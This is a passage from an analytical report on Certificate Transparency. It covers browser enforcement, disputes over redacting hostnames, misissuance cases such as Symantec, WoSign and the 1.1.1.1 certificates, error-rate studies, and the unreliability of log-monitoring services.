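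These CAs did not have to explain the faulty certificates, because CAs are allowed to issue unlogged certificates on purpose, and some customers want them for systems that browsers never connect to. If the CAs had misissued certificates, they would have had to publish incident reports, answer questions in public and disclose the failure at their next audit. Browsers rejected the faulty certificates without anyone having to investigate the CAs or prove that they were at fault.

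Refusing unlogged certificates did less to help the CAs' customers, who had paid for certificates that didn't work properly. A week after Ayer's first public warning, only five of the 16 CAs had fixed their systems. A reader of the post said that a relative's business site showed warnings in Safari, and that the relative struggled to reach anyone at the hosting company GoDaddy who understood the problem. Ayer expected never to learn what had caused most of the failures. Refusal kept unlogged certificates out of browsers, but it did not require CAs to explain their mistakes or prevent new ones.

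### Cost, outside dependence and Google's power

Symantec opposed compulsory logging from the start. Hall (2013), writing for the security company Trend Micro in *Upcoming changes to Google Chrome's certificate handling*, replied to Symantec's objections and agreed that Google should introduce the system in stages. Symantec complained that a CA would be unable to issue certificates whenever too few outside logs responded. It compared this to making Google get outside approval before publishing an advertisement. A CA could run its own logs instead, but Symantec thought that many small CAs couldn't afford to. Embedding receipts also meant signing every certificate twice, on equipment that was already one of a CA's largest investments. Despite the expense, the logs would only detect misissuance, not prevent it.

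DigiCert, which had already built support for CT, disagreed. In the same discussion, Jeremy Rowley (2013) reported that the work had taken one developer about a week. He argued that CAs should pay for the remedy because DigiNotar had exposed a weakness in their own business. DigiCert even wanted Google to require logging for every certificate from the beginning, since attackers were more likely to exploit the cheaper kinds of certificate. DigiCert's experience showed that a commercial CA could support logging, though not what it would cost other CAs.

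Symantec proposed filling the logs with certificates found by crawling the web, which would have been cheaper but would have missed the most dangerous forgeries. An attacker can show a forged certificate to the intended victims alone, as happened with the google.com certificate in Iran, and a crawler elsewhere would receive the genuine one.

Symantec's worry about depending on outsiders turned out to be partly right. For years, every certificate needed a receipt from a log run by Google. The *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update* defended this as a way to avoid arguments over which other operators were independent. But it also let a failure at Google stop certificates from being issued everywhere. A contributor to *Security Research*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, recalled that such a failure stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates on 30 November 2018. *Chrome CT Policy Update*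 (O'Brien, 2022) removed the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 and asked for receipts from two different operators instead.

The CAs also objected to Google making the decision alone. Symantec wanted the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, to debate any change to extended-validation certificates. Google replied, in *Improving the security of EV Certificates*, that it was setting a condition for a badge that Chrome granted, and that nobody had given it a reason to change its plans. Google later took the same approach to deciding whether Chrome would accept a certificate at all.

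Dropping the Google-run log did not end that power. Firefox and Microsoft Edge both use Chrome's list of logs, and Mozilla tells log operators to apply to Google but reserves the right to reject a log itself. Apple keeps a separate list. The European Union has since disputed browser makers' power to decide which certificates to accept.

### Hostnames that companies wanted to hide

Logging a certificate for payments.example.com makes that name public permanently. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) warned that exposing every name would give attackers a blueprint of a company's secure servers. In PKI Consortium's *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016), a trade group of CAs supported compulsory logging but feared that names would reveal products before their launch. It also noted that people who run websites under their own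 names could never remove their personal details from a log. Both wanted the private part of the name redacted, so that the log showed only ?.example.com.

The fear of attackers was justified. Scheitle and colleagues set up a honeypot, a decoy for attackers, and found that outsiders were using names to choose targets for scanning within minutes of the names being logged. The logs contained millions of names that started with "cpanel" or "webdisk", which suggest a login page for managing a server. The logs were also a much better source of names than guesswork. One popular hacking tool came with a list of 101,000 likely prefixes, but only 16 of them appeared in the logs.

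In *Name Redaction*, Sleevi (2016) nevertheless announced that Chrome wouldn't accept redacted entries unless somebody solved the problems they created for domain owners. Suppose the bakery's monitor finds an entry for ?.bakery.example that the bakery didn't order. The bakery would have to ask the CA for the full name. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of the debate, explains why this is hard to arrange. If the person who requested the certificate can block the disclosure, an attacker can too, but if that person has no say, somebody could misuse the procedure to expose names that a legitimate owner had good reason to hide. Other readers of the log also couldn't tell a forged certificate for www.example.com from a legitimate one for an unreleased product.

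Some participants doubted that the question had ever been open. Richard Salz, who supported redaction, wrote that the conclusion seemed "pre-ordained", which Sleevi called too cynical. Entrust, Comodo and the Japanese CA Secom tried again in November 2017, proposing that each CA set up a formal procedure for enquiries from domain owners. In *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, Mill (2017) answered that the US General Services Administration and Department of Defense were comfortable with logging full names. Speaking personally, Mill added that depending on secret hostnames for security was dangerous, and that companies would probably redact far more than they needed to.

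Owners who want to hide a name still have three main options:

- A wildcard certificate, such as one for *.example.com, covers many hostnames without listing them. But companies tend to put the same key on hundreds of servers, and an intruder who steals it from one can impersonate them all.
- A private CA doesn't have to log its certificates. But the company has to install its root on every device that connects, including those of suppliers and contractors.
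- A public CA can issue an unlogged certificate. But only browsers that the company manages can be set to accept it.

Hostnames also leak in other ways, such as through the lookups computers make to find a server, but the logs made them much easier to collect. Browser makers accepted this harm to some companies because redaction would have helped attackers and careless CAs avoid detection.

### Software that does not check

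The rules protect people only when they use software that enforces them. Mail programs, chat programs and most DNS clients, which look up the addresses behind domain names, don't require receipts, so an attacker who controls a CA can use an unlogged certificate against their users. According to Chromium's documentation, other products built from its code don't enforce the rules by default either, because a product that updates slowly could reject certificates recorded in newer logs. The system doesn't cover certificates for signing email or software.

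To get a rough idea of the gap, Scheitle and colleagues monitored encrypted connections leaving the University of California, Berkeley, between April 2017 and May 2018. In 67% of them, the connecting software signalled support for receipts. This is a poor measure of enforcement, since a program can signal support without rejecting certificates that lack receipts, or check embedded receipts without signalling. The data also predate enforcement by Apple and Firefox.

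Other software still benefits indirectly. CAs usually log a certificate without knowing which programs will use it, so a mail server's certificate is often logged too. This helps expose a CA's mistakes but does little against an attacker who keeps a forged certificate out of the logs.

### Five conditions for a chokepoint

Browsers served as an enforcement chokepoint because nearly all certificate use passed through them and they could refuse any certificate that lacked proof of logging. Five conditions made this possible. These are drawn largely from one successful case, which can't show that every logging system needs all five, but the failures and delays along the way suggest why each one mattered.

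1. **Nearly all use passes through it.** A forged certificate for a website is of little use if browsers reject it. The same certificate can still work against a mail program, because no browser stands between that program and the server.

2. **It can check the proof cheaply at the moment of use.** A browser already has the receipts and the logs' public keys when it opens a page, so it can check the signatures in about two milliseconds without contacting anyone. Firefox's long delay shows that even a small loss of speed can hold up enforcement.

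3. **It can refuse at a tolerable cost to itself.** Users blame the browser when a site doesn't load, and some switch to another. Langley (2014), in *Updated Certificate Transparency + Extended Validation plan*, wrote that if distrusting a log made 1% of the internet "go dark", Chrome essentially couldn't do it. Chrome kept the cost down by starting with a badge, exempting old certificates and waiting until most CAs were ready.

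4. **Such parties are few enough to move together.** CAs had to satisfy only a handful of browser makers. Those companies didn't all act at once, but Chrome was big enough to force the change, and Apple followed within months. If a hundred small browsers had shared the market, the first to refuse unlogged certificates would probably have lost its users before CAs took any notice.

5. **Few others have to change.** Five CAs could supply receipts for almost the whole web, while millions of site owners carried on as before. Key pinning offered protection too, but each owner had to set it up correctly, and few ever did.

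## Judging the results: which bad certificates the logs exposed

The logs' clearest success was against Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities (CAs). Outsiders twice found certificates in the logs that Symantec should not have issued, and browser makers stopped trusting its certificates in 2018. Few other cases are as clear, and several of the best-known bad certificates were discovered without the logs.

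Certificate Transparency (CT) deserves credit for exposing a bad certificate if somebody found it in a log and would probably not have found it otherwise. Being in a log isn't enough, because nearly every certificate now is, including bad ones discovered in other ways. In *Follow up from weekly meet*, Rasmus Dahlberg sent a colleague a list of incidents that help explain the purpose of CT, but added that clear examples of logs detecting or preventing something were harder to provide. The list included the interception of the chat service jabber.ru, which Dahlberg thought monitoring would have exposed much sooner.

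| Case | What brought it to light | Credit to the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec's google.com precertificate, 2015 | Google found it in the logs | Strong |
| Symantec's partner CrossCert, 2017 | A researcher searched the logs | Strong |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | A complaint from GitHub | Partial |
| French government agency, 2013 | Probably Chrome's list of acceptable keys | None |
| Indian government agency, 2014 | Unknown | None established |
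| SSL.com, 2025 | A researcher exploited the flaw and reported it | None |

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued an extended-validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google discovered it through the logs. Symantec had created it during an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe any users were at risk.

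Google would probably not have found the certificate without the logs, since neither Chrome's built-in key list nor a web crawler can catch a certificate that nobody uses. It was in the logs because of Chrome's rule for extended-validation certificates, which had taken effect that January.

Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited its records again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered.

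The logs directly exposed only a handful of these certificates. Symantec's audits found the rest, but the company looked again after Google showed that its first count was wrong. The certificates for unregistered domains broke the rules, but nobody could use them to impersonate a real site. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice from 2009 to 2015. Some of Symantec's testing staff could request certificates through old tools that bypassed review, and reviewers sometimes skipped checks when a colleague made the request. Symantec fired three employees.

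### CrossCert and the disputed total

Andrew Ayer searched the logs for certificates with words such as "test" or "example" in the details about their holders, and on 19 January 2017 he published about 270 suspicious ones from several CAs. In *Symantec Response T*, Medin (2017) wrote on Symantec's behalf that its CAs had signed 127 of them. All 127 were requested by CrossCert, a Korean partner that could check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's name. Symantec cut off CrossCert's access the day Ayer published his list, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

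This is an even stronger case for the logs, because the other safeguards had failed. Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers told staff to override the flags, and Mozilla found that Symantec had no process for reviewing overrides. CrossCert's auditor, the Korean arm of Ernst & Young, had given it a clean report for the year to June 2016. That audit could not have caught any of the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued them all either before June 2012 or after June 2016. The next audit might have caught some, months later. Symantec also learned that CrossCert had saved money by having the auditor sample fewer of its issuing CAs, which the auditor did not disclose in its report.

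Nobody could tell from the logs how many other certificates were bad, because a log entry doesn't show whether anyone checked the applicant. The certificates CrossCert issued did not even show that it had issued them, and it had kept incomplete records of its telephone checks. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates, and three other partners had issued more than 20,000. One of those three had badly trained staff and an insecure network. In all, more than 30,000 certificates were in doubt, although investigators had confirmed only 127 as misissued.

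Some participants in the public discussion wanted Symantec to revoke all the certificates immediately. Symantec refused, arguing that mass revocation would disrupt customers and that CAs should reserve it for clear security risks. It promised to recheck the certificates instead. Ryan Sleevi asked which rule allowed this, since the industry's rules required prompt revocation. Mozilla also pointed out that for the three other partners, Symantec was relying on the partners' own records, which might be unreliable.

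*Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that Google proposed very severe measures against Symantec in March 2017. The browser makers then agreed to withdraw trust gradually. From May 2018, under Mozilla's schedule, Firefox would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it would drop Symantec's roots, with some exceptions. The certificates to be rejected first dated from before Symantec had to log every certificate it issued.

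Treitz and Künnemann cite the case as a success for CT, and they are right about the two discoveries. But Mozilla's file on Symantec also records failures that no log would have revealed, such as letting UniCredit run a CA for years without proper audits. The investigations began with log searches, but much of the case for removal came from auditors' reports and Symantec's own answers.

### WoSign and StartCom

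*Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) reports that GitHub's security team told Google on 17 August 2016 that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had issued an unauthorised certificate for one of GitHub's domains. Böck explained that somebody who controlled only a subdomain of github.io had obtained a certificate for github.io itself. The public investigation that followed brought out a more serious accusation, that WoSign had been backdating certificates.

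The motive for backdating was to avoid a ban on SHA-1, an old hash function that was no longer secure. CAs could not use it in new certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the CA itself sets. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identified 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015.

Receipts from the logs proved that six WoSign certificates were backdated. The logs' timestamps, which a CA can't alter, were 10 to 28 days later than the dates on the certificates. WoSign had issued 898 extended-validation certificates with embedded receipts, and in none of the others did the two dates differ by more than 51 hours. WoSign conceded that it had misissued the six, but blamed delays and a software bug. The six had receipts only because Chrome required them for its extended-validation badge, so even that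 mild early rule produced useful evidence.

For the other 56 certificates, Mozilla needed different evidence:

- **A researcher's test.** In July 2016, a researcher changed a setting in StartCom's system for requesting certificates and received a WoSign certificate that used SHA-1 and bore the December date, as a report in Mozilla's bug tracker describes. WoSign conceded that it had misissued the two certificates produced this way.
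- **Working hours.** WoSign normally issued this type of certificate during the Chinese working day, with a visible dip at lunchtime. The 62 certificates had times spread across all 24 hours of a Sunday. Mozilla saw this pattern in online archives of certificates, so it is circumstantial evidence to which the logs may have contributed.
- **A customer's timetable.** On 8 June 2016, a StartCom certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, appeared in the logs, one day after Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate had expired. It too bore the date 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The log entry proved only that the certificate existed by June, but Mozilla thought backdating much more likely than a purchase six months early.

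WoSign at first denied the wider accusation and later admitted backdating 64 certificates, according to PKI Consortium (2016).

Mozilla also found that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, in November 2015. Company documents, which a Hebrew-speaking lawyer checked, proved the purchase. StartCom's certificates supported the finding. Their serial numbers took on a quirk found in WoSign's, and the days when StartCom issued few certificates moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

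The logs were therefore only partly responsible for the removal of both CAs. Without them, Mozilla would still have had GitHub's complaint, the researcher's two certificates and the proof of the hidden purchase, and that evidence might have been enough. But the logs' receipts made the charge of backdating much harder to deny.

### Bad certificates found by other means

On 3 December 2013, Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) traced them to an intermediate authority under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Somebody had used the intermediate's certificate in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network, with the users' knowledge. Google didn't say how it found the certificates, only that it "became aware" of them. Seth Schoen's *New bad Google MITM cert* (2013)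 said at the time that "they caught it with pinning", meaning Chrome's list of acceptable keys, which had also exposed the DigiNotar forgery.

The next case involved India's National Informatics Centre, a government agency whose certificates Windows trusted through Microsoft's root store. The Hacker News' *Google catches Indian Government Agency with Fake Digital Certificates* (2014) reported that Google discovered the forged certificates on 2 July 2014. Google had details of four, three for its own domains and one for Yahoo's. However, Gheorghe's *Google Blocks Rogue Digital Certificates from India* (2014) quoted Adam Langley as saying that Google knew of others and that the scope was unknown. A reader commenting on Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) asked how the company had detected the certificates, but nobody replied. Google could plausibly have detected them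 through pinning, but this is a guess.

Neither case counts against CT, because no browser required logging at the time. Both show that pinning could catch a forgery in use, at least for the few pinned domains. The Indian case also shows that a warning about one Google certificate does not reveal what else the same CA has signed, as a complete log would.

SSL.com's failure in April 2025 is a fairer test, since Chrome and Apple had enforced logging for years. SSL.com let applicants prove control of a domain through an email address listed in the domain's public records. Because of a bug, it also treated the domain in the email address as verified. Anyone with a mailbox at a large provider could potentially obtain a certificate for the provider's own domain. SecurityWeek's *SSL.com Scrambles to Patch Certificate Issuance Vulnerability* reported that a researcher used the flaw to get a certificate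 for aliyun.com, Alibaba's cloud site, and then told SSL.com. The company had wrongly issued nearly a dozen certificates for seven legitimate domains. Even with all of them in the logs, only the domains' owners could have recognised them as wrong.

### Errors in 240 million certificates

Individual scandals are weak evidence of how often CAs make mistakes. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured the error rate with ZLint, a program that runs 220 checks on a certificate. They took the checks from the technical standard for certificates and the industry's Baseline Requirements, and applied each check only to certificates issued after the rule behind it took effect. They ran ZLint on 240 million browser-trusted certificates in Censys, a search engine that collects certificates from the logs and scans of the internet.

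| Year | Certificates | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Most of these errors were formal. In the most common one, the CA left the site's main name out of the field that should list every name the certificate covers. Other errors included invalid characters and missing identifiers. Such mistakes can cause software problems, but they don't suggest that an attacker obtained the certificate.

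ZLint could not have found many attacks anyway, because it examines only the certificate and cannot check whether the CA verified that the applicant controlled the domain. A forged certificate for google.com could pass all 220 checks, and the bakery's genuine certificate could fail because of one wrong character.

Scheitle and colleagues found similar mistakes in 16 certificates whose embedded receipts were invalid. GlobalSign, which issued 12 of them, had changed the order of the names between the precertificate and the final certificate. In a certificate from the Hungarian CA NetLock, the two versions contained entirely different names. NetLock revoked the certificate but did not explain what had happened.

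Small CAs did much worse than average. Nearly half of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied had errors in at least 10% of their certificates. A correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates reported for seven organisations because bugs in the paper's certificate checker had caused them.

Formal errors may still be a warning sign. Among 16 issuers with more than 100,000 certificates each, five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to Symantec or WoSign. This pattern is suggestive, but the five issuers represent only two companies, and Kumar and colleagues found no such relationship among small CAs. They recommended using the results to decide which CAs to examine more closely rather than to punish CAs directly.

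### From a discovery to a penalty

Ayer's post about the CrossCert certificates counted as a formal problem report, which obliged Symantec to start investigating within 24 hours. The CA is then supposed to revoke the bad certificates and explain publicly what went wrong. Anyone can question the explanation on Mozilla's forum. The day after Symantec published its account of CrossCert, Sleevi replied with eight groups of questions, including whether Symantec had warned its partners after the 2015 scandal.

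The companies that run root stores decide on the penalty. They can't fine a CA, but they have several ways to limit what its certificates can do:

- **Block a certificate or an intermediate authority.** Google did this to Thawte's precertificate and to the French intermediate.
- **Restrict the domains.** Chrome limited ANSSI to domains ending in .fr and those of French overseas territories. WoSign proposed a similar limit to the Chinese market, but Mozilla refused because its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else.
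- **Impose conditions.** Google made Symantec log every certificate from June 2016 and asked for an outside security audit.
- **Reject new certificates.** Chrome stopped trusting certificates that WoSign and StartCom issued after 21 October 2016.
- **Remove the roots.** This ends the CA's business with browser users, and it was the final outcome for Symantec.

Rejecting only new certificates spares existing customers, but a certificate authority can evade the rule by backdating, so Mozilla threatened to remove WoSign immediately and permanently if it backdated again. Whalley wrote that Chrome accepted older certificates only if they met its CT rules or belonged to known customers, and warned that some customers' certificates would still stop working.

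Penalties have come much faster for some CAs than for others. DigiNotar lost browsers' trust within days and WoSign within about two months, but Symantec's roots stayed trusted for three years after Google found the first precertificate. Symantec's size is one likely reason. In July 2017, its brands accounted for more than five million valid certificates in Kumar and colleagues' data, compared with about 730,000 for WoSign and StartCom. Whalley also accused the managers of WoSign and StartCom of actively trying to mislead the browser makers, which made a second chance less likely.

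Root stores still need to know how a CA works internally, which the logs don't show. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* announced that CAs whose roots Firefox trusts for websites must obtain more detailed audit reports for periods starting in July 2027 or later. It explained that ordinary reports reveal little about a CA's specific controls or how the auditor tested them.

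### Whether the logs deter misissuance

A CA now has to assume that anyone might find its mistakes, and that a bad enough one could end its business. This ought to make CAs more careful and especially discourage deliberate misissuance, but nobody can measure how much misissuance, if any, it has prevented.

The falling error rate is weak evidence that logging deterred errors. The rate dropped from 12.4% to 2.9% between 2012 and 2014, before Chrome enforced any logging rule. Researchers were already collecting certificates by scanning the internet, and CAs were still adapting to the Baseline Requirements, which dated only from 2011. GoDaddy's faulty certificates mostly came from one bug, which the company fixed in 2013.

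Much of the later fall in the error rate came from growth in the number of certificates issued. If CAs had issued as many faulty certificates in 2017 as in 2015, that growth alone would have cut the rate from 0.5% to about 0.035%. The actual rate was 0.02%. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates automatically, accounted for 37 million of the 61 million certificates valid in July 2017, and only 13 of its certificates contained errors.

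Automatic checking is another explanation, but an incomplete one, because most of the fall happened before Peter Bowen released certlint, an earlier checking program, in early 2016. A CA can run such a program before it signs a certificate, without using logs. Outsiders, however, need certificates to check, and the logs supply them. The log search site crt.sh has ZLint built in, so some of the benefit of checking is also due to CT.

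Symantec provides the best evidence that logging did not strongly deter improper issuance. Google had publicly embarrassed the company over test certificates in 2015, and from June 2016 Symantec had to log every certificate it issued. Its partner CrossCert still issued the last of its improper test certificates on 18 January 2017, the day before Ayer published the list. The threat of exposure had not changed the behaviour of CrossCert, whose managers were willing to override on-screen warnings.

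## Getting the logs read: too few monitors

Browsers got nearly every certificate logged, but they can't make anyone read the logs. In February 2024, a Croatian certificate authority (CA) began issuing unauthorised certificates for an address that Cloudflare uses. The CA logged all twelve, but Cloudflare, which runs both logs and a monitoring service, took more than 18 months to notice.

Browsers can check receipts, but they have no similar way to check that somebody has read an entry and found it legitimate. Usually only the domain's owner can judge that, so to check it, browsers would have to require the owner's approval for each certificate. This would create work for millions of site owners, and key pinning, which put a similar burden on them, failed to spread. A log of AI agents' actions could have the same problem, since often only the customer knows whether a payment was approved.

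Monitoring is therefore voluntary, and each owner has to search the logs or sign up for alerts. Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, warned that "nothing happens" if owners do neither. Ristic's employer, Red Sift, sells monitoring, but two recent cases support the warning.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the address 1.1.1.1 to look up domain names. A device has to reach this service before it can look up any name, so the service's certificate must include the numerical address.

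According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

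The danger was limited because Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not trust Fina, although Microsoft did. An attacker would also have needed a certificate's private key and control of the victim's connection. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but it probably couldn't have seen one on the victim's own network. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

Cloudflare admitted three failures in its own monitoring:

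- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- It filtered alerts too little. Cloudflare manages so many names that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and one posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September through its programme for reporting security flaws, but its staff mishandled both. Cloudflare began investigating only after a report appeared on a public mailing list, and declared an incident 31 hours after the first private report.

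The logs already held the evidence, and Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring the incident. Microsoft started blocking them that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, also described the certificates on Mozilla's public forum, and other participants soon found more of Fina's mistakes. One certificate covered 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Others listed private network addresses or domain names with spaces in them. A space in a domain name is an obvious error, but apparently nobody had looked. Mozilla had never trusted Fina, which may be why the people who scrutinise CAs on its forum had paid it little attention.

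Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because most programs that look up domain names don't require receipts, so Fina's certificates could have worked in them without being logged. Ristic reported in June 2026 that Chrome's rules now require the CAs in its root store to log precertificates. That rule would not have applied to Fina, which Chrome did not trust.

### The interception of jabber.ru

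Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service that has operated since 2000. On 16 October 2023, its administrator connected to it and saw a warning that the certificate had expired. The certificates on the server were all current, so somebody between the administrator and the server was presenting a different one.

Four days later, ValdikSS (2023) published the results of an investigation in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP*. The Record describes ValdikSS as a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher who worked on the case. The attacker had intercepted traffic inside the networks of Hetzner and Linode, which hosted the service's machines in Germany. The attacker's equipment answered connections to the main chat port, decrypted the messages and passed them on.

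An attacker in that position can also get genuine certificates by answering in the server's place when a CA checks who controls the domain. Let's Encrypt issued the attacker six certificates: one on 18 April 2023, two on 25 April, two on 18 July and one on 13 October.

ValdikSS confirmed that the interception was under way by 21 July and thought it might have started in April. It affected every connection to the main chat port. The attacker could download users' unencrypted message history, alter messages and send new ones from their accounts. ValdikSS suspected that the German police had ordered the hosting companies to set up the interception, but had no confirmation. A break-in at both companies was possible but much less likely.

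All six certificates were in the logs, but the investigators found them only after the expired certificate had revealed the attack. An alert about the April certificate could have reached the administrator three months before the first confirmed interception. ValdikSS put log monitoring first in a list of ways to detect such an attack from its first day. Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) describes a plan by the people behind XMPP.is, another chat service, to set up monitoring.

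Ristic argues that logs deter attackers even when nobody monitors them, because the record is permanent and an attacker can't be sure nobody is watching. This attacker obtained six logged certificates anyway. A more careful attacker could have used unlogged ones, since most chat programs don't check receipts.

The owner could also have blocked the certificates in advance by publishing a record that names the only CA account allowed to obtain certificates for the domain. Landau, who wrote the standard for these records, concluded from the known facts that one would have stopped this attack (*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, 2023). But Landau also acknowledged their limits. The owner has to sign the domain's records cryptographically so that an attacker can't alter them on the way to the CA. A CA that breaks the rules can still ignore the record, and Fina had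 already failed to make a more basic check.

### How much the monitoring services missed

Most owners who monitor the logs use an outside service, so they depend on that service to find every relevant certificate. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, Li, Lin and colleagues tested five such services by searching for certificates for the 1,000 most popular websites in October 2018 and 5,000 less popular ones in January 2019.

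Nobody has a full list of the certificates issued for other people's domains, so Li and colleagues combined the results from all five services and measured how much of the total each had missed. They couldn't count certificates that all five missed, so the true gaps may have been larger.

| Service | Certificates missed, 1,000 most popular sites | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million |
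|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% |

The services did much better on small sites, which averaged fewer than nine certificates each, compared with 389 for the popular sites. But Facebook's results were incomplete for 160 of the 1,000 small sites in the last column, and even one missing certificate could be the forged one. Almost every missing certificate came from a CA that a major browser or operating system trusted.

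The range of 12.6% to 52.3% applies only to the 1,000 most popular sites, though Sun, Lin and colleagues quoted it in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024) as if it covered all 6,000. Their own trial provides better evidence about what went wrong. They searched six services for certificates for almost 4,000 domains every day from 25 January to 16 March 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. Daily searches let them distinguish certificates that a service was slow to show from those it never showed.

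| Service | Missed at least once | Never shown during the trial | Time for late certificates to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | Up to 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | Up to 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | Up to 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | Up to 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days for most |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | Up to 4 days |

The second column makes some services look worse than they were. Most of SSLMate's gaps came from failed searches for two large domains on two days in February, and SSLMate reported the errors to users. SSLMate and crt.sh eventually showed every certificate, while Entrust never showed more than half of them.

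Sun and colleagues identified 14 potential faults, none of them in SSLMate's service. An attacker could have used some of them to hide a forged certificate:

- **Capital letters.** Entrust's search treated capital and small letters as different. A search for www.facebook.com would have missed a forged certificate for WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm, although browsers ignore the difference.
- **Long lists of names.** Censys failed to process most certificates whose lists of domain names ran to more than 8,830 characters.
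- **Long lists of results.** Facebook's service lost certificates when it split its results into pages. After Sun and colleagues reported the fault, Facebook fixed it but limited each search to 10,000 certificates, starting with the oldest. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired ones.

Google fixed one fault, but replied that its service did not meet the 2013 standard's definition of a monitor and that nobody should rely on it for deep security analysis. Google had suspended the service by the time the study appeared.

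These measurements are at least six years old, and the services have changed since. Even in 2020, the results could go out of date quickly. Crt.sh never permanently missed a certificate during the trial, but in May 2022 it returned only 80 certificates for taobao.com, about 140 fewer than Sun and colleagues expected.

### The cost of reading every log

Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary domain owners could not realistically read the logs themselves. In 2018, the smallest set of logs that would cover Chrome's rules grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Sun and colleagues cite figures showing that new entries across the logs rose from about 6 million a day that year to 15 million in 2022. If entries stayed the same size, that would be roughly 85 gigabytes a day. Storage matters less than Li and colleagues suggest, because an owner who cares about only one domain can discard nearly all of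 this after checking it, but the owner still has to download everything.

A search service has to keep the data, so SSLMate's database takes up 51 terabytes. A newer service, Merklemap, had more than 100 billion rows in a 16-terabyte database. Its developer said the hardware for each copy cost about €28,000 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Merklemap runs a 16TB PostgreSQL*). A company can easily afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer, and somebody also has to keep the system running.

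Few organisations monitor Certificate Transparency logs. Sun and colleagues knew of twelve outside monitoring services, two of which had suspended operations. Five of the remaining ten let users search for certificates, and the other five only sent alerts.

Investigators rely heavily on one of these services, crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo runs for free. ValdikSS used it to find the jabber.ru certificates, and Zhang linked to its entries when reporting Fina's. Cloudflare had its own monitor but used crt.sh to investigate the Fina case because it was convenient to search.

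Crt.sh has struggled to keep up with the logs it monitors. Sectigo's *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress* (2024) described a backlog of about 357 million entries, which the company cleared that January. Sectigo's *Backlog on monitored logs* reported that crt.sh had fallen far behind again after its systems slowed on 30 October 2024. It did not catch up until spring 2025.

The trouble returned in 2026. In the forum thread *Crt.sh not updating*, a user reported that new certificates for their domains had stopped appearing around 30 April. Sectigo's *Revamping crt.sh* (2026), posted on 28 May, said every server behind the site was constantly overloaded and copies of the database were freezing almost daily. Sectigo had last rebuilt the system in 2019 and was maintaining it on a "best-effort basis". In a later thread, *Crt.sh seems down?*, a member of the Let's Encrypt forum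 called the site's errors "exceedingly, and sadly, common" and said they had seen no timetable for fixing them.

Owners can easily mistake a delay like this for good news. The user whose certificates stopped appearing knew that some were missing, but an owner who hasn't ordered any expects to see none, and can't tell a broken feed from a month with no new certificates.

Monitors also have to adapt to new kinds of log. According to agwa.name, they must make major changes to support the design behind the Sunlight software, although CAs can submit certificates as before. Almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 use this design.

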